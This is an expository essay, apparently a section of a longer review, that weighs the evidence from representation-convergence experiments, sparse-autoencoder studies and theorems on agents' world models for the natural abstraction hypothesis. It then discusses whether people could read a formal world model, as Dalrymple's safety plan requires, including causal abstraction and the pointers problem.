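Jenner and colleagues observed that no theorem showed that evolution or machine learning produces minds that use natural abstractions. The 2025 results do not provide one, since they describe what follows if two agents have latents of the right kind. Eisenstat's theorem suggests that two representations with good condensation scores should agree on their concepts. Kirchner has computed these scores for features of a small transformer and of GPT-2, but has not tested for that agreement. Jenner and colleagues advise readers to base their confidence in the hypothesis mainly on examples and experiments, and Wentworth himself calls it mainly an empirical claim.

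## Evidence that different minds and models form the same abstractions, and evidence against

The theorems on natural latents and condensation do not settle whether real minds converge on the same abstractions, so answering that question requires experiments. Neural networks are the easiest to study, because researchers can record how two networks represent the same inputs and compare the representations directly.

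### Pictures and captions

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a single shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. This goes further than Wentworth's hypothesis, which requires different minds to share certain summaries but not to arrange everything else in the same way.

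Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each pair *i*, a vision network supplies the *k* pictures that it places nearest to picture *i*, and a language model supplies the *k* captions that it places nearest to caption *i*. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists:

*s*ᵢ = |*N*_image(*i*) ∩ *N*_text(*i*)| / *k*.

With *k* = 10, two networks score 0.3 if they share three of the ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated networks would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher, and took this as a sign of convergence.

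*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran this test with far more data. For the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score on the original 1,024 pairs was 0.135, so about one neighbour in seven coincided. The score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one in a hundred, when the search covered 15 million captioned images. It fell because a larger collection contains closer matches, and the two networks differ on which match is closest. For example, in a small collection the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and both networks select it because nothing closer is available. In a large collection, the vision network selects a car in the same pose, while the language model selects a caption that names the same model of car.

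The larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer matches than the ten nearest out of 1,024. This alone does not explain the fall, since pairs of networks that both handle text, or both handle images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1 per cent of items, the agreement between pictures and captions held steady as the collection grew. Smaller tests with video and sound gave the same pattern. The networks seem to share broad categories but not a finer arrangement of items.

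Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the researchers also tried generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes. Longer captions raised the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When the researchers compared how the networks rank all pairs of items by similarity, a vision network and a language model agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as two vision networks did. Within single classes the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so fine detail does not fully explain the shortfall.

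The link with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the 2024 study. The earlier rise did not continue among the stronger models when capability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. All the vision networks in these comparisons came from the DINOv2 family, so nobody yet knows what would happen if language models and vision networks improved together.

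### Two corrections to the measure

Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to two causes. The first is width, the number of entries in each representation. If two networks with widths *d*₁ and *d*₂ produce independent, standardised representations of *n* items, the sum of the squared sample covariances between their entries has the expected value

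*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1),

which is far from 0 when the networks are wide and the sample is small. In the 2024 test *n* was only 1,024, and the widest networks had about 8,000 entries. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 and 40 layers offer 1,200 chances of an accidental resemblance.

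Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture meets a random one, and to repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that a score would exceed by chance only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If τ is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14, and a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They add that similarity scores have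 no true scale, so the results are evidence of convergence, but not proof.

Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, and that the "local" agreement that remains after the correction is therefore the same coarse agreement they found.

Coarse agreement between vision and language networks still gives some support to Wentworth's theory, which ties abstractions to redundant information. A reader can recover the category "car" from either a photograph or its caption, but can usually recover the car's pose only from the photograph. The theory therefore predicts that the networks will share the category and not the pose. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the networks may have the same categories either because the world contains them or because people chose what to photograph and what to mention. These experiments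 cannot separate the two explanations.

### Translation without a dictionary

The evidence is stronger when both networks process text. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector that search engines and databases can compare with other vectors. Two such models place the same passage in unrelated positions, so their vectors are not directly comparable. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models using only a set of vectors from each, computed from different texts.

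Such training relies on translating a vector into the other model's space and back, which should return the original vector. The translator has no matched examples to learn from, so it must use similarities in the shape of the two sets of vectors. Jha and colleagues report that the translated vectors point in nearly the right direction for pairs of models that differ in architecture, size and training data. The match is close enough that someone who stole only the vectors could infer sensitive facts about the documents they represent.

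This result is hard to explain unless the models organise text in much the same way, and it fits the high agreement that Koepke and colleagues found among language models. But all these models learned from text written by people who already share concepts. Koepke and colleagues also warn that attempts to match pictures with text without paired examples have worked on restricted image collections and do not extend to realistic data. The result therefore provides little evidence about a system that learns mainly from scientific instruments, as a system that builds a formal world model might.

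### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems from Google DeepMind apply to any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, whereas experiments can test only existing networks.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose score depends on its decision and on several variables in its environment. The agent must decide well after interventions on the environment, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. If it decides optimally after every intervention in a large class, its decisions alone are enough to determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

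A constructed example shows how decisions reveal probabilities. An agent bets on whether the fan in a building works or is broken, and earns a point for a correct bet. If nobody interferes, the fan is broken with probability *q*, which the experimenter does not know. The experimenter tells the agent that she will break the fan with probability *r* and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that the fan is broken is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*, and an optimal agent switches its bet to "broken" when this passes one half. If the agent switches at *r* = 0.375, then *q* must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The experimenter can therefore work out *q* from the agent's behaviour, and the number 0.2 need not appear anywhere inside the agent.

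The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its score. It therefore covers tasks such as classification but not tasks in which the agent acts on the world. It also recovers only the variables that affect the score. For example, an agent scored on the oxygen in a building can be optimal without modeling carbon monoxide, if carbon monoxide does not affect the score.

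Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed the restriction on acting. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the state fully, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Its success rate on every such goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate. An experimenter can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

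√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the agent must commit in advance to obtaining a given outcome either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. Its choice shows which it can achieve more reliably, and a series of such choices narrows down *P*. In experiments, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that clearly violated the competence assumption. Another theorem in the paper shows that the choices of an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

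The bound is much less informative for rare events. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.0001, the error is at most 0.0015, 15 times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as many times more likely than it is. To bring the error bound down to 0.0001, the agent would have to handle chains of about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and needs a narrower range of goals.

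These theorems help with one weakness of the translation theorem for natural latents, which is that it applies only to agents that make identical predictions. Two agents that both succeed at long chains of goals must both assign common events probabilities close to the true ones, so their probabilities for those events must also be close to each other. They may still differ widely about rare events.

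The researcher chooses the variables or states, and the theorems recover the probabilities that connect them. This does not show that the agents use the same concepts. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, although it would have no entry for "temperature" or any other summary.

### Features that change with the random seed

Wentworth also expects abstractions to come in nearly separate pieces. Researchers can look for such pieces inside a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many. If *x* is the activity at one layer, a common type computes

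*f* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc),

*x̂* = *W*_dec*f* + *b*_dec,

where TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to 0. Training brings *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. The list *f* may have tens of thousands of entries, but only *k* of them, often 64, can be active at once. Each entry is a feature, and one column of *W*_dec gives its direction. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as adverbs of frequency.

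A random "seed" determines the numbers that training starts from. If a network's concepts form one discrete set and sparse autoencoders find it, autoencoders trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched the features of the two runs and counted a feature as shared if its directions in both runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Some of the other features were still meaningful. For example, one run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the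 other run responded to fragments of words.

Later studies found very different shares. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds and varied *k*. All three studies use the 0.7 threshold, but the rest of their criteria differ.

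| Study | Network | Number of features | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Features with a match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Features with a match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, *k* = 64 | 16,384 | Average chance that a feature reappears in another run | about 75% |
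| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, *k* = 64 | 8,192 | Features with a match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, *k* = 128 | 8,192 | Features with a match in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, *k* = 256 | 8,192 | Features with a match in both other runs | 3% |

The percentage of features that two runs share depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the autoencoder gets more features or is allowed to use more of them at once (a larger *k*), and rises with longer training. An older design, which penalises activity instead of fixing *k*, gave more stable features.

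Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, objected to the pessimism and reported a consistency of 0.80 with suitable training. This figure is the average similarity of the paired features, so it does not show what share of them matched. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or three quarters of the pairs could be identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.20. They also showed that under ideal conditions, including perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied data, two runs must find the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that the usual TopK design does not meet the paper's definition of a uniquely determined result, although changes to the design bring it much closer. It adds that two runs with similar directions may still differ in which features they activate for a given input.

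Gerasimov and colleagues offer the most useful explanation of the unstable features. Most features in their study reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing a group of unstable features harmed the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and parts of words. Yet taken together, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the network's activity, so each run seems to describe that region with different axes.

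These axes resemble the arbitrary blends of speed and temperature that Wentworth expects minds to avoid. In part of GPT-2's activity, the autoencoders find only blends, and each run finds different ones. This is mild evidence against the claim that abstractions are discrete. Every autoencoder in the comparison was applied to the same network, so the instability may come from the autoencoders rather than the concepts. The stable features also carry most of the information the network needs for its predictions, much as one would expect of natural abstractions.

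The unstable features in GPT-2 were also rarer, active on 0.18 per cent of words and word fragments, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. But Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone predicts only weakly which features will recur, and that whether a feature has close neighbours within its own autoencoder is a better predictor.

### Two cameras and a pixel game

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. He imagines two systems that explore the same world with the same goals and differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to dismiss this example because the difference so obviously comes from the cameras. But he suspects that for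 any abstraction, one could build a system whose senses prevent it from forming that abstraction.

He then varies the other conditions. In a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. The player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One program plays perfectly with separate instructions for each of the 36 pixels, and another plays just as well with two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". Only pressure to keep the program short produces the abstraction. Programs under the same pressure but with different goals form different abstractions. A program that scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner 4 × 4 square needs the categories "rim" and "middle" instead of the two halves.

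Harwood says that if the hypothesis requires systems to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

The commenter who replied in most detail accepts only one of his conditions, that the systems must live in mostly the same environment. The commenter argues that different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Different goals and constraints should not matter in the long run, provided that they reward general abilities and the system acquires those abilities. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but those should still come from the same discrete set. The commenter grants that a mind could reason correctly without natural abstractions, for example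 by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this could take exponentially more computation or data.

Another commenter changes the pixel game so that both programs play on one board. Each must now predict the other, so each needs all four concepts. This answers Harwood with his own example and suggests that an AI system that has to deal with people would have reason to learn human concepts, whatever its goals. It also changes what "natural" means, because a concept learned in order to predict people is natural only while there are people to predict.

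The evidence from other species and cultures is mostly anecdotal. Koepke and colleagues borrow the term *Umwelt*, or perceptual world, from Uexküll and Kriszat, who argued in 1934 that every animal inhabits its own. A tick's consists of differences in heat and a bat's of echoes, and the two may overlap very little. A commenter on Harwood's post argues the other way, citing deaf-blind people such as Helen Keller, who learned to speak by relying on other senses. Her case shows that people can do without particular senses, but she had a human brain and human teachers, so it doesn't settle whether very different minds converge.

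One commenter notes that different cultures have measured length in metres, yards, cubits and stadia, which suggests that distance, but not the metre, is a natural abstraction. Similarly, a mind could have the concept of oxygen without the safety feature's threshold of 19.5 per cent.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Harwood complains that whenever he describes systems with different abstractions, defenders agree with him but say the hypothesis is about something else. He suggests dropping the name and discussing what people think is true about the world. His complaint is fair to the extent that the hypothesis has no fixed conditions, because if defenders can blame any failure on the sensors, the goals or a lack of ability, no observation can count against it.

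According to the detailed reply, a lack of convergence among systems with different goals and constraints would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the hypothesis only covers highly capable systems, so a defender could still dismiss such a result by saying the systems weren't capable enough. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to decide beforehand how to measure general ability, then check whether systems with different goals share more concepts as their ability rises.

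The work on vision and language networks comes closest to such a test. Koepke and colleagues report a levelling-off among stronger language models, which should lower confidence in the hypothesis. This result is not decisive, because a vision network is a narrow system and a defender can reasonably say that the hypothesis doesn't cover narrow systems. A comparison of two generally capable systems with different goals, one of which learned from something other than human text and pictures, would be much harder to dismiss.

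The claim that abstractions are discrete can also be tested. It is false if equally capable systems place the boundaries of their concepts at arbitrary points along a continuous range, even if those concepts overlap a lot. The unstable features in GPT-2 are weak evidence of this, but a convincing test would compare different networks using a method that reliably finds discrete concepts where they are known to exist.

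Alex Altair suggested to Harwood that the hypothesis could be restated as a matter of degree. In this version, small changes to a system's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and only far more contrived goals would change them a lot. Harwood likes the idea but knows of no work that measures the similarity of two goals, or of two sets of abstractions, in the way it requires.

A much weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only that some natural abstractions exist. One commenter offers the counting numbers and the difference between "full" and "empty" as proof. Few people would deny this version, but it is not enough for a safety plan, which needs particular abstractions to be natural.

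### From "tree" to "catastrophe"

Networks have been shown to agree on concepts such as trees and cars, which appear in many photographs and sentences and whose examples look much alike. An event that kills everyone has no recorded examples, and the ways it could happen have little in common physically. An engineered disease, a poisoned atmosphere and the slow loss of control over the food supply resemble each other mainly in what they do to people. Agreement about common objects is therefore weak evidence that a different mind would group these events together and exclude harmless ones.

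The theorems do not fill this gap, because they show only that a capable agent must model common transitions accurately. Its relative errors about rare transitions can be large, and the events that a safety feature must detect are rare by design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by a commenter on Harwood's post, would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on facts about the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". Death and suffocation are closer to the first kind of concept. "Catastrophe" is a less clear case, because people decide partly by their values whether a future without freedom, or with a much altered humanity, counts as one.

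Under Dalrymple's plan, people could build the specification from several simpler concepts, such as body temperature, blood oxygen and access to food, instead of one concept that covers everything. Different minds may well converge on each of these, but the list would also have to be complete, and convergence on the concepts in it is not evidence that no others are needed.

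## Whether people can find and understand such abstractions in a formal world model

A formal world model can contain an abstraction that nobody can locate. For example, it might determine the oxygen level in every building on Earth without having a variable for oxygen, because the information is spread across thousands of unnamed numbers. Anyone writing a safety feature about oxygen would first have to find that information, then check that it represents oxygen and not something that usually accompanies it. Dalrymple hoped to avoid most of this search by having people understand the model from the start.

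### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

His conjecture that this is possible, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, concerns a model that only describes and predicts, and contains no goals. The model must describe enough of the world's important dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. A group of people must also fully understand the same model, in the way people understand existing science. No single person understands all of science, so this standard allows experts to rely on each other.

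davidad admitted that the conjecture was speculative, because MuZero, his example of a program that plans with a learned model, learns that model without any pressure to make it readable. He still thought it much more plausible than the alternative of training one network to go straight from observations to actions and then trying to extract what it knows.

He described the difference with three letters. *L* is what AI systems learn, *H* is what people understand, and *W* is large effects on the world. In an ordinary AI system, learning affects the world directly. He wanted the path to be

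*L* → *H* → *W*,

so that learned knowledge affects the world only through a model that people understand. He accepted that *L* is larger than *H*, and proposed to throw away whatever doesn't fit. He expected this to work for world models but not for policies. The rules of Go are simple, for example, but the best play is far beyond what people understand. People would therefore read the model and leave the policy to the verifier.

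Go is a favourable example because people invented its rules, unlike those of a cell or an economy. There may be no short description of either of those.

Dalrymple gave three reasons why people could manage to read a formal world model: AI systems would draft it, people would review it as programmers review code, and natural abstractions might keep the formal statements short. Version-control software would record each change, who approved it, and where reviewers deferred to one another or agreed to disagree. Some of the AI systems would also look for trajectories that the current model allows but experts would find very surprising.

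That search can expose a false rule that lets impossible things happen, but it is much less useful for finding omissions. If the model leaves out carbon monoxide, no trajectory it generates will show anyone dying of carbon monoxide poisoning, and reviewers will see nothing surprising. The comparison with code review has a similar weakness. A programmer can run the code and see whether it does what its users want, whereas a reviewer of a world model has to judge whether the equations leave out something real.

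### Completeness, cost and review

Kolly and Segerie warned that a sufficiently precise model might need a large part of all human knowledge. They thought it could leave out everything below quantum chemistry, the physics of how atoms bond. The model would not need a complete theory of particle physics, because a policy that passed verification would avoid experiments with unpredictable results. It would still have to cover many scales, each with its own science. Nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, so the model would have to use molecular chemistry where a robot is mixing chemicals and something much coarser everywhere else.

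A commenter with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation replied that nobody is close to the required completeness. Simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take hundreds of processor cores days, and a grain of salt 0.3 millimetres wide contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ such cubes. The commenter's main worry was that a very capable AI system might design a machine that depends on a small effect the usual approximations miss. Another commenter expected a specialised program like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to solve the chemistry.

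Dalrymple handles incomplete knowledge with credal sets, which let a model cover ranges instead of exact values. A commenter who tried to restate the plan under the 2022 post noted that much depends on how wide these ranges are. They must be wide enough to expose a dangerous policy but narrow enough to leave a useful one available.

In the ventilation example, a simple controller keeps the air safe when breathing lowers the oxygen percentage *p* by at most 0.3 points an hour and the fan adds 0.4. If cautious reviewers widen the range to allow a drop of 0.5, the model allows *p* to fall by 0.1 points an hour even with the fan always on, so *p* could drop from 20.9 to below 19.5 within 15 hours. No controller passes, although the real building may be safe. The commenter suggested that if the approach works at all, a small worked example should exist in which only mild and useful policies pass,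 and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had it on his list.

Computer security raises the same difficulty. Another commenter asked whether a model of a computer must include every undiscovered flaw that an AI system might exploit. The reply was that it need not, because training could penalise any action if the model does not rule out an exploit. This is sound in principle, but the commenter doubted that an AI system trained this way could do useful work any time soon.

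Human society may be harder to model than chemistry. Someone answering a question on Kolly and Segerie's post guessed that Dalrymple would want a detailed model of physics and chemistry but only a coarse one of economics and politics. The features would mainly concern bodily harm, such as injury by weapons, radiation or lack of oxygen, so the model wouldn't need to simulate millions of people. This would make the project far more manageable, but a coarse model of politics is a poor basis for features about people losing control of their institutions.

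Building the world model would take time as well as computing power. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major AI laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while others built it, and that the builders would need AI systems close to human generality. They described the reading as a review of two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and compared building the model to writing Microsoft Flight Simulator. One commenter thought 60 years was more realistic than 6.

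The reviewers would also need to understand the language of the model. Dalrymple wanted a single framework that combines several kinds of differential equation, random processes in discrete and continuous time, and probabilistic programs, all with credal sets. Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesian theory, that only three people fully understand the main series of posts on it. Dalrymple mostly needs credal sets, which are far simpler than that theory, and with good software a lung specialist could check the equations for lungs without learning the underlying mathematics. Somebody would still have to check how those equations interact with the equations for ventilation, drugs and fire, which depends on the framework.

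In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected more generally that a proof only establishes something about the symbols in a model. A guarantee about the physical world also requires an accurate model and accurate data about the starting conditions, and he argued that people have neither for living things and societies. Dalrymple had once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell on similar grounds, saying that the map is not the territory. He later agreed with Russell that people could plausibly make good enough models, though he thought this would probably require credal sets.

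Dickson's point about starting conditions is weaker for systems that keep measuring. Suppose each oxygen reading in the building may be wrong by up to 0.1. The controller leaves the fan off only when the reading is at least 20.5, so the true value is then at least 20.4, and an hour later it is at least 20.1. The proof still holds even though nobody knows the position of any molecule. But this works only because the engineers knew to measure oxygen and had an instrument for it. Dickson's objection still fully applies to a new pathogen, for which no sensor exists.

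### A test for a good simplification

A model that covers many scales needs a standard for deciding when a coarse description can replace a detailed one, and that standard must require more than accurate prediction. Suppose a warning lamp in the building lights whenever *p* falls below 19.5. The lamp predicts low oxygen perfectly, but unscrewing the bulb does not restore the oxygen. A description that treats the lamp and the oxygen as one variable will fail when someone changes one without changing the other.

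Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires the coarse description to be right about interventions too. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it for causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a rule, for example by holding the fan on whatever the controller decides. Let *L* now stand for a detailed (low-level) model and *H* for a simple (high-level) one. One map, τ, turns detailed states into simple ones. A second map, ω, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

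τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where *L*ᵢ is the detailed model after the intervention and "Run" gives the resulting state. In words, intervening on the details and then simplifying must give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening.

Suppose the building has two equal-sized halls, with oxygen percentages *x* and *y*. The simple model includes only their average, *p* = (*x* + *y*)/2. Each hour, people use 0.2 points in each hall, and the fan adds 0.4 points to each hall but cannot raise either above 20.9. The simple model therefore predicts that switching on the fan will raise *p* by 0.2 in an hour. The table tests this prediction for three starting states, all with *p* = 20.0.

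| Halls at the start | Halls after an hour with the fan on | New average | Prediction from *p* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 and 20.0 | 20.2 and 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 19.8 and 20.2 | 20.0 and 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 19.1 and 20.9 | 19.3 and 20.9 | 20.1 | 20.2 |

The two routes agree in the first two cases but disagree in the third, because the second hall is already at its maximum. A better formula for *p* won't help, since the same average and the same intervention lead to different results. The modellers could keep both halls as separate variables, or use the average only when the air is well mixed. They could also let the simple model return the range from 20.1 to 20.2. That range includes every possible outcome, so the simple model would be a sound abstraction.

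A variable can pass the test and still be unsuitable for a safety feature. Suppose the halls start at 18.5 and 20.6. After an hour with the fan on, they are at 18.7 and 20.8, and the average has risen from 19.55 to 19.75, exactly as the simple model predicts. The average stays above the limit of 19.5, so the safety feature is 0 throughout, even though everyone in the first hall is breathing air below the limit. Causal abstraction can establish that a simplified account of what happens to *p* is correct, but people still have to decide whether *p* is what they care about.

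### Looking for causal variables in neural networks

If an AI system learns its world model as a neural network, people will have to find the high-level variables afterwards. Researchers already do this on a small scale. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test a guess about how a network solves its task. Suppose a network adds three digits, and the guess is that it first adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain place. The researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity at that place with the activity recorded there for 4, 5 and 6. If the guess is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

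One successful swap is weak evidence for the guess, but the guess implies a result for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 ways to choose three digits, so a complete test needs a million pairs. Swapping gives better evidence than showing that the sum can be read from the network's activity, because a network may contain information it never uses.

The 2021 study applied the method to BERT, a language model, after training it to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT correctly judged 88 per cent of hard new examples, and its internal activity partly matched the structure of a logical procedure for solving them. A simpler network scored 46 per cent and showed no such structure.

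Such variables rarely correspond to single neurons. Suppose one neuron holds *a* + *b* and another holds *a* − *b*. Neither holds *a*, and changing either one alters both *a* and *b*. But half the sum of the two neurons is *a*, so a researcher who rotates the axes can find *a* and change it without changing *b*. In later work described by Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. The researchers could not match the expected procedure to any sets of neurons, but they found it after rotating the axes.

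Rotations and other linear maps have since become the usual tool. Researchers have used them to look for variables in language models that track arithmetic, sentiment, remembered facts, the state of a game and whether a statement is true. Some of these variables help predict behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as when a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers is given the price in a different currency. The model tends to be right when it has matched the new input to a procedure it already uses.

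All this work assumes that the maps are linear. That assumption fails for some small networks trained to repeat sequences, which store symbols in curved, layered arrangements, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. The searches also require a person to propose a variable first. They could help a reviewer find oxygen in a learned world model, but they would not alert a reviewer to carbon monoxide if the reviewer had never thought of it.

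### When the map does the work

More flexible maps can find non-linear representations, but an extremely flexible map makes the search worthless because it can calculate quantities that the model doesn't represent. Suppose a model of the building stores only how many people were present each hour and whether the fan was running. A sufficiently flexible map could calculate the oxygen level from this record, but that wouldn't show that the model represents oxygen.

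Sutter and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry in 2025, and Geiger and colleagues discuss the result at length. If a network solves a task, has enough room for an algorithm that also solves it, and loses almost no information from layer to layer, then some map exists under which the network implements that algorithm. This holds for every such algorithm, including ones that imply contradictory descriptions of what happens inside the network. The maps are extremely contorted. Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered networks built for the purpose, although their proof showed that the maps existed.

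The same caution applies to the translation theorem for natural latents, because the function it guarantees may be extremely complicated. A reviewer who finds a simple map from the model's variables to oxygen has learned something about the model, but if the map requires an enormous network, the reviewer may have learned only that oxygen can be calculated from the information available.

Geiger and colleagues accept even contorted maps as a minimal form of implementation, because they still allow someone to control the network in principle. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations, and that this is unlikely if the map uses quantities foreign to how the system works. They add that a more powerful search method can more easily find a map that fits the examples used in the search but fails on others.

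For safety features, the map's accuracy in new situations matters most. A map fitted to data from ordinary days may match the true oxygen level between 20 and 20.9 per cent but be badly wrong at 12 per cent. Unlike scientists who study brains, reviewers can set a formal model to almost any state, including a disaster that has never happened, and test the map there. But they can only test disasters that they think of or that an automatic search finds.

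### The pointers problem

Finding a known concept in an unfamiliar model is difficult, but in 2020 Wentworth described a deeper difficulty, which he called the pointers problem. People care about things such as friends, forests and freedom, which are variables in their own models of the world, and not directly about the positions of particles. A much better model might have no variable that corresponds to one of these things, and then nobody can say what it would mean for an AI system to protect that thing.

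In the eighteenth century, for example, chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle went out in a sealed vessel because the air had filled up with it. Suppose a mine owner of that time had specified that the air must never become saturated with phlogiston. A modern model contains no phlogiston, but "low in oxygen" is a reasonable translation of "saturated with phlogiston" for the cases the owner knew, in which candles went out and miners suffocated. The translation is less clear for air with a normal share of oxygen and a lethal trace of carbon monoxide, in which a candle would burn but a miner would die. This air meets the specification if the test is whether a candle burns, but not if the test is whether it serves the owner's purpose of keeping miners alive, and the concept of phlogiston does not determine which test is right.

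The translation theorem removes the pointers problem for concepts that meet its conditions. Temperature comes close to meeting them. Oxygen concentration probably does too, for people who already know chemistry.

The theorem requires both sides to assign the same probabilities to what they observe. The mine owner and the modern model don't meet this condition, because he would expect a miner to be safe wherever a candle burns and the model would not predict that. The pointers problem is most serious when one model predicts better than the other. A version of the theorem that allowed for small disagreements would help, but if a system is worth consulting about unfamiliar dangers, its predictions about them are likely to differ from people's by more than a small amount.

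Other concepts may fail because they are not natural latents. For example, a patient may care a great deal about whether they freely consented to an operation, but the answer may depend on a private thought that left no trace in the records or in anyone else's memory. An outside observer could not then recover the answer from several separate parts of the world, as redundancy requires.

Dalrymple's plan offers a practical way around part of the problem. People would first learn the improved model and then state their wishes in its terms, as the mine owner could have done after studying modern chemistry. Whenever the world model gains new concepts, the version-control software for preferences would mark older statements that need rewriting. People would then revise them, much as programmers update their work when the underlying code changes.

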